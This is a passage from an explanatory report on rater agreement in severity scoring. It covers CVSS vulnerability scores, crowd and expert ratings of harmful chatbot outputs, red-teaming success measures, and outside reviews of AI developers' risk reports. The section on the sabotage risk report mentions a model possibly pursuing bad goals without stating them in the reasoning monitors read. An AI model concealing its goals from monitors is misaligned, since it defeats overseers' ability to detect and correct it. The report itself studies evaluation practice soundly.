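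Missing information is a common cause of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues discussed disputed scores with the NVD, six other scoring organizations and seven further experts, and assigned causes to 12 examples. In five, the description lacked detail, and in five, one side knew something the other didn't. The NVD's analysts often assume the worst when a report doesn't mention something. For one flaw in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Google Inc. as of 09/17/2025* (2025), Google rated the loss of availability None, while the NVD rated it High because the report listed no limiting factors. Marta made the same kind of assumption about the saved payment cards.

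More information doesn't always resolve disagreements between assessors. Four organizations scored a flaw that lets an attacker escape from a software container, and they disagreed about attack complexity and the privileges an attacker needs. Two analysts who had carried out the attack told the researchers that it needs high privileges, an answer none of the four had chosen. Yet all five sets of answers give scores from 7.5 to 8.6, which are all rated High, so the severity level alone doesn't show the disagreement.

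### How the US database assigns scores in 2026

Measured disagreement fell sharply after January 2025, but this may not mean that assessors agreed more often. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of organizations differing from the NVD on at least one answer for a typical flaw fell from 48% to 16%. Better reports may have helped, since descriptions of ten words or fewer fell from over 20% of the total to 2.4%. But the count treats a flaw that the NVD hasn't scored as agreement. The NVD had a backlog of unprocessed flaws, and if it scored a smaller share than before, measured disagreement would have fallen without any more agreement. The researchers give no later figure for flaws scored by both the NVD and another organization.

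In April 2026, NIST announced that the NVD would concentrate on the riskiest flaws instead of trying to analyze all of them. The NVD no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organization that registered the flaw has supplied one, according to The Hacker News (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* notes an exception for scores that NIST thinks don't fit the flaw. Users can also ask NIST to review a score.

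Most new flaws will therefore have only one score, often from the vendor of the affected product. Users will see fewer conflicting scores but lose an independent second rating. Future comparisons will also be harder to interpret, because if the NVD mainly rescores flaws when it doubts the first score, scores for flaws with two ratings will differ more often than they would in a random sample.

### What CVSS 4.0 changed

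FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023, and it revises several of the questions that caused trouble:

- Scope is gone. Assessors now rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems that the attack affects.
- User interaction has three answers instead of two. "Passive" covers ordinary use, such as opening a page that contains stored malicious code, and "active" covers deliberate steps, such as accepting a security prompt.
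- Attack complexity is now two questions. One covers defenses that the attacker has to get around, and the other, called attack requirements, covers conditions that have to be present on the target.

The new user interaction answers directly address the dispute about stored cross-site scripting. Removing Scope may help less, because assessors still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends and the next begins, which is the boundary people found confusing. Assessors also now answer 11 questions instead of 8, which gives them more chances to differ. According to Zhang and colleagues, the group that maintains CVSS held several meetings after the release to clarify user interaction, and revised its guidance.

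Nobody seems to have tested whether agreement rose with version 4.0. Zhang and colleagues studied version 3.1 and left the comparison until more 4.0 scores exist. Aviv and colleagues had eight raters answer the 4.0 questions for the AIVSS study, but the agreement they reported is for the final AIVSS levels. A fair test would give the same flaws to two randomly chosen groups, one using each version, and compare the agreement within each group on both answers and severity levels.

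### What carries over to AI findings

The retailer's assessors face several of the same problems: a rubric that doesn't specify whether a routine click counts, a report that omits what the agent can access, and no shared rule about worst cases. These problems don't depend on the technology, so there is little reason to expect people who assess AI findings to avoid them. Like software vulnerability assessors, they probably also change some of their ratings when they return to a report.

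Pairs of raters in the AIVSS study gave AI threats the same level 92% of the time, compared with 41% for the eight software flaws. But the AIVSS raters had practice examples and a specified deployment, and the formula often turned different answers into the same level. The contrast suggests that preparation and the design of the scale strongly affect agreement, though the studies differ in too many ways to show how much each contributes.

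Some sources of disagreement about AI findings rarely arise with software. A software flaw usually responds to the same input the same way each time, but the courier story worked in only three of twenty attempts. If the story's true success rate is 15%, an assessor who tries it ten times has about a 20% chance of seeing it fail every time. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether there is a finding to rate.

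The CVSS base score is supposed to stay constant, so researchers can treat a change after nine months as inconsistency. Under Anthropic's CJS, however, a jailbreak's level should fall when other tools can do what the jailbreak enables. Anyone repeating the nine-month test on jailbreaks would have to tell assessors which tools to assume were available. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish inconsistency from a justified change.

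CVSS also leaves users the difficult step of adjusting the base score for their own systems. *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics* reports an experiment with 29 master's students in which the guidelines for this step were significantly harder to apply to a segmented network than to a simple one. The tools and data an AI agent can access often determine most of the harm, so assessors of AI findings have to do this step themselves.

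Finally, CVSS avoids most questions of value. Assessors rate how much confidentiality, integrity and availability an attack destroys, but not how much the loss matters to the people affected. Critics have objected that CVSS ignores danger to human life, such as from a flaw in a medical device. For the retailer's leak, Marta and Joel could agree on every CVSS rating without deciding whether exposing someone's address is a harm in itself. Assessors using a rubric for AI findings that covers emotional dependence or loss of dignity have to make that kind of judgment, and the software studies don't estimate how often they would agree.

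## How consistently annotators rate harmful model outputs

Safety annotation routinely involves value judgments of this kind. Developers pay people, many of them crowd workers without specialist training, to read a model's outputs and say how harmful they are. Several projects have published agreement figures, but in most of them annotators judged whether an output was harmful or an attack worked, not how severe the harm was.

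### Rating whether an attack succeeded

Anthropic released an early large dataset of this kind in 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 US crowd workers made 38,961 attempts to get language models to behave badly. After each conversation, the workers rated their success at making the assistant "say something bad" from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

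To see whether other people would agree with the attacker's ratings, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings.

Fleiss' kappa counts near misses, such as a 3 against a 4, as full disagreements, so part of the first rise probably comes from ignoring these splits. The second rise could mean that attackers judged the result against what they had hoped to get. But the reviewers shared a chat channel where they could ask questions and compare examples, so they may have developed a common standard that the attackers didn't have.

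Success also differs from severity, since an attacker who wants a mild insult and gets one can fairly give a 4. Ganguli and colleagues asked how harmful and how actionable the outputs were, but saw no clear signal and didn't report the results. They also doubted that all the crowd workers knew enough to judge instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine.

Researchers still mostly count successful attacks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 reported a success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Success can mean that the model did what the attacker asked or that its output could hurt someone. Wan labeled 1,040 responses for the study, counting instructions for weapons or hacking as successes even if they wouldn't work, but counting fake news only if it could plausibly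 cause harm. One model answered a request for fake news with a story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the study's automated evaluators flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

The eight automated evaluators were unanimous on 89% of the responses. But they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that Wan had labeled successful, so the high overall agreement came mainly from responses that were easy to recognize as unsuccessful.

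### Rating harms that nobody has observed

Farsight is a tool that helps people who build applications on language models think of ways the application could hurt someone. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the tool with 42 people who prototype such applications. The participants listed 895 distinct potential harms, thinking of some themselves and picking others from the tool's suggestions. Seven raters scored the harms, with three rating each one. All seven had experience in responsible AI, and four had co-written the paper, so they knew more about the subject than most crowd workers do.

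The raters used a four-point scale to say how strongly they agreed that the people named in the entry were likely to suffer the harm and that "this harm will severely impact this stakeholder". Quadratically weighted kappa, averaged over pairs of raters, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, though a figure caption in the paper gives 0.11 and 0.10. On severity, seven of the 21 pairs agreed less than chance would predict.

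The paper prints the individual ratings for some of the harms, including 21 that concern a tool for shortening emails. Two raters gave these the same severity rating 30% of the time. Random ratings in the same proportions would have matched about 35% of the time.

Imagined harms may be harder to rate because there is no transcript to check. The raters could see the application's prompt and purpose, but the description of the harm was often a sentence or less. One entry was just "Prompt injection attack", and its severity ratings were 2, 1 and 3. Another, that a wrong summary might damage journalists' reputations, got 1, 3 and 4. To rate that one, raters have to imagine the error, the journalist and whether an editor catches it, so one might rate the harm from a misspelled name while another rates the harm from a libel suit.

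The wording probably also let likelihood affect the severity ratings, since a harm "will" severely affect someone only if it happens. One entry described a hypothetical toxicity filter that fails to protect customer-service staff from abusive customers. Its three raters gave it 3, 1 and 3 for both likelihood and severity. In several other entries, the rater who found a harm very unlikely apparently also gave it the lowest severity. The study included no observed harms for comparison, so it can't show how much of the disagreement arose because raters had to imagine the harms.

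Wang and colleagues found that people listed more harms after using Farsight, but that the average severity of those harms didn't change significantly. Low agreement also weakens this second finding. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of only 0.23 for the average of three ratings, so the researchers could easily have missed a real change in severity.

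### A hundred opinions on one conversation

With only three raters per item, the result depends heavily on who they are. If 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 35% of the time. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected enough ratings to see how opinion divides on each conversation. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations between people and a chatbot, with 60 to 70 ratings each. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people in the US, recruited to cover several age and ethnic groups.

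Crowd raters answered 16 questions about possible problems, such as unfair bias or misinformation, for each of the 350 conversations with yes, no or unsure. A single yes made the verdict unsafe. About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The crowd raters didn't rate severity, but in-house experts separately sorted the conversations into benign, debatable, moderate and extreme.

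The crowd's majority verdict differed from a trust and safety expert's on 34% of these conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the other way around. Many raters may still have seen the problems the expert saw, because a majority vote labels a conversation safe whether 2 out of 100 raters object to it or 45 do.

Even with this many raters, the figures depend on choices about the data. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That is sensible, but the second rule would also remove someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe. Which group agreed most also depended on the statistic. Latine raters scored highest on a measure of inter-rater reliability, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer.

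### Stricter groups and groups that order harms differently

One group of annotators can differ from another by scoring everything higher, or by disagreeing about which outputs are worse. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a two-part measure, responsiveness to severity, that helps tell these two kinds of difference apart. It compares a group's scores, from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), with a reference that labels each item safe or unsafe.

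Weighted recall area (WRA) is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item got a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures:

WRA = sum over scores s of P(score = s, if unsafe) × P(score < s, if safe)

Monotonic precision area (MPA) checks whether each step up the scale means something. Precision(s) is the share of items scored exactly s that the reference labels unsafe, and it should rise as s rises. On a scale from 0 to 4:

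MPA = 1/6 × sum over scores s, and over every score i below s, of [Precision(s) − highest precision at any score up to i]

The calculation skips scores that the group never used, and a negative result counts as 0. Dividing by 6, the largest possible total on this scale, keeps MPA between 0 and 1. Mishra and colleagues then take the harmonic mean of the two parts.

Suppose three groups score the same eight outputs, four of which the reference labels unsafe:

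| | Scores for safe outputs | Scores for unsafe outputs | Mean | WRA | MPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Group B | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Group C | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Group B is stricter than Group A. If a score of 3 blocked an output's release, Group B would block four outputs and Group A only two. But Group B orders the outputs exactly as Group A does, so its responsiveness is the same, and subtracting one point from each of its scores would remove the difference. Group C has the same mean as Group A, so comparing averages would not reveal that the two groups disagree about which outputs are worse. Adjusting for strictness would not remove this disagreement.

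Mishra and colleagues applied the measure to crowd ratings of AI-generated images, grouping raters by combinations of ethnicity, age and gender. With trained raters' labels as the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA but a similar WRA to other groups. Raters in these groups separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as others did, but their finer distinctions matched the reference less closely. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of images labeled unsafe in the reference didn't rise consistently as scores went from 1 to 3.

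When the rest of the crowd was the reference instead, the Black groups scored lowest on both parts. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may not capture how historically marginalized groups perceive severity, and that the trained raters' guidelines may have covered this better. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, MPA was lower among groups for whom religion was important and among LGBTQ+ groups. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores.

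A low result therefore shows that a group disagrees with a particular reference, not that it rates carelessly. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measure to exclude groups, but they suggest picking the most responsive raters within each group. This could favor members who agree with the reference and lose the perspective that made the group worth consulting.

### Matching annotators to the content

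If some people notice harms that others miss, a developer can assign those people the relevant outputs. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. Their red-teamers produced 8,360 chatbot conversations. Two annotators rated whether the model had broken a given safety rule in each conversation, using a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken". Medical professionals rated medical conversations, fact-checkers rated those on public affairs, and members of a demographic group rated attacks aimed at that group. For comparison, people outside the group also rated some of these attacks.

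In-group annotators judged that the output broke the rule in 45% of cases. For out-group annotators, the figure is 30% in the paper's text but 39% in its table. The table also shows 41% for out-group annotators on each of the two rules, hate speech and stereotypes, so the true overall figure is probably about 40%. The gap between the groups was clearer for hate speech (50% against 41%) than for stereotypes (44% against 41%), where it could be due to chance.

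The groups also seemed to object to different things. In-group members more often flagged indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while out-group members appeared more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. So besides being a little stricter, the in-group annotators probably ranked the conversations differently, which the percentages alone don't show.

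When two annotators' ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person arbitrated, reading the conversation and both written explanations before giving a rating and reasons. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings. Arbitrators typically weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side, and often identified the point in dispute, such as whether a fictional story can "promote" a stereotype. But because they had read both arguments, their ratings weren't independent. The two-step threshold also misses some important disagreements. "Probably broken" and "probably not broken" are one step apart, so two annotators could disagree about whether the model broke the rule at all without triggering arbitration.

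Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for judging outputs as broken or not broken, both well below the minimum of 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends. Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. For example, annotators differed over whether to blame the model when an attacker had tricked it.

### Harms the categories missed

Annotators may also disagree because the form has no category for what bothers them. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them, taken from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of adversarial examples. The form offered categories such as violent, sexual and stereotyped, plus a box for comments. The annotators left 5,372 comments, but a third of the annotators wrote none and 14% wrote more than 20 each.

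Fear was the emotion annotators mentioned most, 233 times, including in many comments on images marked as not harmful. Others were disturbed by distorted faces or misplaced body parts, which developers usually treat as quality flaws. Some annotators also judged the prompt, although the instructions told them to focus on the image. One wrote that an image was harmless but its prompt was not. Annotators who count the prompt will score such an image differently from those who ignore it, and the reason for the difference won't be clear from the scores alone.

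Appeals to morality were also common in the comments. Appeals to protecting others, or to purity and disgust, were associated with higher harm ratings and slightly lower agreement.

On the form, annotators also rated, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. Average scores for the first rating ranged from 0.70 among White annotators to 1.09 among Black annotators. For the second, the averages for the five ethnic groups ranged from 1.04 to 1.24, roughly half the gap. Agreement on individual images was also higher for the second rating (0.658 versus 0.568), although the opposite is stated in the paper's text. If a rubric's only instruction is "rate the harm", each annotator has to choose which of the two to rate.

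### Noise to average out, or information about who is harmed

If disagreement between annotators is noise, each output has one true severity, and the average of their ratings should be close to it. A team should then report a single severity level with a margin of error.

A team can instead treat disagreement between annotators as information about who gets hurt. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets. They argue that harmfulness depends on choices about prompts, categories and metrics, and so isn't a fixed property that a test can detect. On this view, an average can hide a serious harm to a few people, so a team should report how the ratings were spread and who gave the high ones.

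Both views are probably partly right. The in-group annotators in STAR noticed particular things that others missed, which is hard to dismiss as noise. But they flagged only slightly more conversations overall, and alpha was just 0.50 even though many annotators already had a background that matched the content. Most of the disagreement must therefore have another source. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and unclear items.

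Repeat ratings would help distinguish annotators' lasting views from slips, but these studies mostly collected one rating per person for each item. When security practitioners repeated their CVSS ratings after nine months, they changed 43% of the severity levels, so some apparent differences in annotators' perspectives are probably just as unstable.

Suppose the retailer asks 20 customers to rate the leak of a home address, and 14 say Low while six say Critical, so the median is Low. If it asks them again a month later and a different six say Critical, the split is mostly noise, and the retailer can fairly report Low with a wide margin of error. If the same six say Critical, and each of them has an abusive former partner, the leak is Low for most customers and Critical for people in their position. The retailer should then report both levels, and its release policy has to specify which one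 it uses.

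## How consistently experts and auditors rate severity

The retailer could still get such splits if it asked specialists instead of customers. Specialists know more about what can go wrong, but their training also gives them views about which consequences matter. In one detailed study, experts rating harm from AI hardly agreed because those views differed so much.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

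The low reliability figure for severity that illustrated averaging earlier comes from a study by Jafari and colleagues. They asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, addiction, eating disorders, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and other mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 responses each, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which.

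The three raters first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and some practice ratings. Each then independently rated every response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with the full rubric on screen. For severity of potential harm, 1 meant that death or irreversible harm was likely, 3 meant reversible or limited harm, and 5 meant no foreseeable harm.

| | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
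| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialty | Children and adolescents | Adults | Both |
| Clinical experience | 4 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| Main concern, from interviews | Whether the response could hurt someone | Whether the person would go on to seek help | Whether the response suits the user's culture and circumstances |
| Mean severity score | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Mean score for boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |

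"Boundaries" is how clearly the response explains the limits of an AI and advises professional help. It had the lowest agreement of the eight factors, and active listening had the highest:

| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 |
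| All eight factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 |

The pooled ICC is higher than the ICC for six of the eight factors, probably because pooling counts the differences between factors as real variation. The 95% confidence interval for the severity ICC is 0.102 to 0.272, so even its upper bound indicates poor reliability.

Some of this is due to the responses themselves. The mean severity scores show that the psychiatrists considered most of them nearly harmless, which left little real variation to detect. The rubric also mixes likelihood into severity by using words such as "likely", "possible" and "very unlikely" to describe the severity levels. Severity and likelihood scores had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists barely separated the two.

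### Why the ICC is positive when alpha is not

The two statistics treat differences in strictness differently. Suppose Marta, Joel and Ruth score four findings from 1 to 5:

| Finding | Marta | Joel | Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The raters order the findings identically, yet the ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.125 and alpha is −0.18. Alpha compares how far apart two ratings of the same finding are with how far apart two ratings drawn at random from the whole table are. Ratings of the same finding always come from different people, who differ in strictness, while random pairs sometimes come from the same person and so are closer on average. The mean squared difference is 4.67 within findings and 3.94 in the whole table, which makes alpha 1 − 4.67/3.94. The ICC estimates the variance from strictness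 separately and adds it to the denominator, which can shrink the result toward zero but can't make it negative.

Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low. But the difference in strictness between the psychiatrists could produce a negative alpha on its own. Jafari and colleagues also point out that when psychiatrist A gave a response a 4 for boundaries, psychiatrist C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so C's score hardly depended on A's score or on the response.

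For severity, the gaps in strictness are smaller and may explain only part of the difference. Another likely cause is how each statistic measures distance. The ICC uses the numbers themselves, so agreement on a rare 1 or 2 among many 4s and 5s counts heavily. The usual alpha for ordered levels bases distance on how many ratings lie between two levels, so splits between 4 and 5 count for more and rare low scores for less. If the psychiatrists agreed on a few dangerous responses but not on whether an ordinary one deserved a 4 or a 5, the ICC would exceed alpha. Whether that happened would matter to a safety team, but it can't be determined from either figure.

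### Clinical views and the highest stakes

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist C gave high marks for boundaries only if a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements are principled, and that more calibration would either fail to resolve them or push the experts into a false consensus.

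The case is persuasive for boundaries, where C applied one standard to nearly everything, though the rubric also contributed. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement", which favors C's reading, while a score of 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description, so each psychiatrist had to decide how to score it.

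Psychiatrist C gave the mildest severity ratings of the three, since C's scores were the highest and a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high scores to mean that C saw the most potential for harm. If high scores did mean more harm, averages of about 4 to 4.7 would imply that the typical response put someone's life or health in serious danger. C was also the strictest about boundaries, so a generally stricter outlook can't explain both sets of ratings.

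The psychiatrists also had to imagine the person reading the response, since their expertise couldn't tell them who that was. B remarked that a colleague might picture a different patient, for whom the same words would be harmful. A pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on topics where mistakes would do the most harm. Averaged over all eight factors, their scores deviated by 0.598 points on responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.602 on responses about hallucinations, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points, with a confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256, so it is probably real but not large. Because the average includes factors such as empathy as well as harm, the gap doesn't establish that severity ratings in particular diverged more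 on suicide.

Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't separate lasting clinical views from ratings that would change on a second reading. C's long run of 2s, however, is too regular to be noise. With three raters, the study also can't show how widely psychiatrists in general disagree.

### Four students and a month of delusions

Raters with much less training agreed with each other far more on a different question. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one per day of a simulated month. The imaginary user starts out stressed and worried about online privacy and ends up convinced that the chatbot is his ally against a conspiracy. One model ended the conversation instead of answering the last message, which left 449 daily responses. Four trained psychology students rated all of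 them.

The main item, recognition stage, had four levels. At level 1, the model treats the user's beliefs as ordinary questions about technology. At level 3, it starts to describe them in clinical terms, and at level 4 it does so consistently. Alpha for this item was 0.761 and the single-rater ICC was 0.820. The students also flagged responses that told the user to stop talking to the chatbot and see a professional, but alpha for this flag was only 0.171.

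| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean recognition stage | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.09 | 2.21 |
| Share of responses flagged | 16% | 38% | 6% | 15% |

Rater 1 scored recognition stage higher than the other three raters did. Those three agreed almost perfectly, with weighted kappas of 0.91 to 0.95, while kappa between Rater 1 and each of them was about 0.7. Sterna and colleagues used the median of the four ratings, which one high rater can barely affect. The raters also agreed well on when a model first switched to a clinical framing, usually to within about three days.

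Several things made recognition stage easier to rate. Four models stayed at level 1 throughout, while the three from the Claude 4.5 generation were at level 4 on 21 to 26 of the 30 days. The levels also had visible markers, such as clinical vocabulary. And neighboring days in one conversation tend to look alike, so the 449 responses amount to far fewer than 449 independent tests of agreement.

The flag needed only a yes or no, but all the raters must have applied it more broadly than its definition allowed. It was meant only for the first response in which a model recommended both things, so fifteen models could have received at most 15 flags, or about 3% of responses. Even the rater who flagged the fewest responses flagged about twice that, and Rater 2 flagged more than eleven times as many. According to Sterna and colleagues, raters had confused advice to get treatment with advice to leave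 the chatbot.

The researchers then split the flag in two and had the flagged responses coded again. Two coders independently checked 43 of them. Kappa was 0.90 for advice to limit or stop using chatbots and 0.68 for any recommendation of professional help. The clearer definitions probably helped, but the comparison overstates how much. There were two coders instead of four, and advice to limit or stop using chatbots was much more common in the responses they checked (about 40%) than in the full set. Kappa tends to be higher when both answers are common, as with Marta and Joel's critical findings.

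To rate severity, assessors must predict what will happen to someone, whereas recognition stage only describes what a model did. The same four students agreed poorly when an item needed more interpretation, with an alpha of 0.350 for how much emotional support a response gave. This suggests that what raters are asked to judge affects agreement at least as much as their qualifications do, though no study has put the same questions to both students and psychiatrists.

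### How outside reviewers grade a risk report

There is little direct evidence on how consistently auditors judge whole AI systems or developers' arguments that their systems are safe. No published study appears to have given one AI system to several independent audit teams and compared the severity levels they assigned. Some studies of developers' documentation use two raters, but they don't measure severity. For example, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), annotators independently double-scored 390 items for how much detail an evaluation report gave.

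The closest cases are second reviews of risk reports. In an October 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by the model that contribute to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each reviewed the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each objection by its effect on the report's main conclusion:

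- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion.
- A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the conclusion.
- A critical issue probably does affect the conclusion.

One minor issue was that Anthropic treated the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as evidence that it was unreliable on complex tasks, when METR thought the two had little to do with each other. A significant issue was that the model might pursue bad goals without stating them in its written reasoning, where monitors would look for them.

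The final review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them, so the counts depend on which draft of the report the reviewer saw.

On this scale, a reviewer who accepts the conclusion can hardly record a critical issue, so the absence of critical issues adds little information beyond METR's overall agreement. To grade an issue, a reviewer must also judge how much the conclusion depends on the disputed evidence. METR complained that Anthropic hadn't made this clear for several of its main claims. Two reviewers could spot the same flaw and grade it differently because they had made different guesses about how much the conclusion depended on the flawed evidence.

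Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the internal review and METR's review both endorsed the stated level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Their agreement is weak evidence of reliability because METR had read a draft of the internal review, and both sets of reviewers started from Anthropic's risk level instead of working out their own. METR (2026) also saw a draft of the internal review when it assessed the sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

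Outside reviewers can also object to what a report leaves out. In another part of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger that its models would automate AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), METR questioned the report's survey evidence because it had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys in its own research. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A reviewer who carefully rated only the risks listed in the report could have missed this one.

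### Panels that grade companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to independent rating. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, gave seven outside experts the same evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. The experts assigned letter grades for the areas they knew best. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

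The institute publishes only average grades and keeps individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the experts agreed. It also let the experts decide how to weight the indicators, so two of them could agree on every fact and still give different grades, as could two officials using the CNAS axes for jailbreaks.

The published comments show one split among the experts, over DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had disclosed almost nothing about how they treat whistleblowers. Some experts found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were also no reported cases of retaliation. Marta and Joel disagreed in the same way about the saved payment cards.

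Some of the index's finer comparisons may depend on who was on the panel. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, so a single changed grade could reverse their order. Comparing areas is also risky, because not every expert graded every area. Grades were lowest for existential safety, meaning plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. Those grades may well reflect poor plans, but they could also reflect strict graders in that area.

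A second organization, SaferAI, rates companies' safety frameworks. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but had its own panel do the scoring. Comparing the two sets of scores would test whether different graders reach similar verdicts on similar evidence, but not whether they would have found the same evidence on their own.

### Finding different problems and rating them differently

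Researchers in usability, who study how easily people can use software, have measured both kinds of disagreement. They call the result the evaluator effect: people who examine the same product with the same method report different problems. The standard measure for a pair of evaluators is:

any-two agreement = problems both found / problems either found

With more than two evaluators, researchers average any-two agreement over all pairs. Suppose Marta and Joel each audit the retailer's agent. Marta lists ten weaknesses and Joel eight, and three are on both lists. Together they found 15 different weaknesses, so their any-two agreement is 3/15, or 20%. If they give the same severity level to two of the three shared weaknesses, their ratings match on 67% of the shared weaknesses but on only two of all 15.

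Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators independently analyze the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 problems they found in total, 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. The evaluators missed severe problems less often, but only 41% of these were found by all four, and 22% were found by only one.

In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, the researchers then removed the differences in detection by giving all four evaluators the full list of 93 problems. Each evaluator picked the ten most severe, and no problem appeared on all four lists.

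*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies and found that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Experienced evaluators as well as novices disagreed, both in detecting problems and in judging their severity. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute this partly to vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem.

Some of the measured disagreement may come from the person who compares the assessors' lists and decides which entries match. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* reports that only one of the studies it examined defined when two descriptions refer to the same problem. If one of the retailer's auditors writes that approval of outgoing mail is ineffective and another writes that a stranger can talk the agent into emailing customer data, they may have found one weakness or two. Treating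 the entries as one raises agreement on detection but may lower agreement on severity, because a failed control and a single leak can deserve different severity levels.

The CVSS surveys, the psychiatrists' study and the delusion study all gave every rater the same items, so they measured only disagreement about ratings. AI auditors probably differ both in which problems they find and in how they rate them. An auditor can test only a tiny share of the requests a model might receive, and chooses which ones to try. Usability evaluators who watched the same four videotapes had far less opportunity to find different problems.

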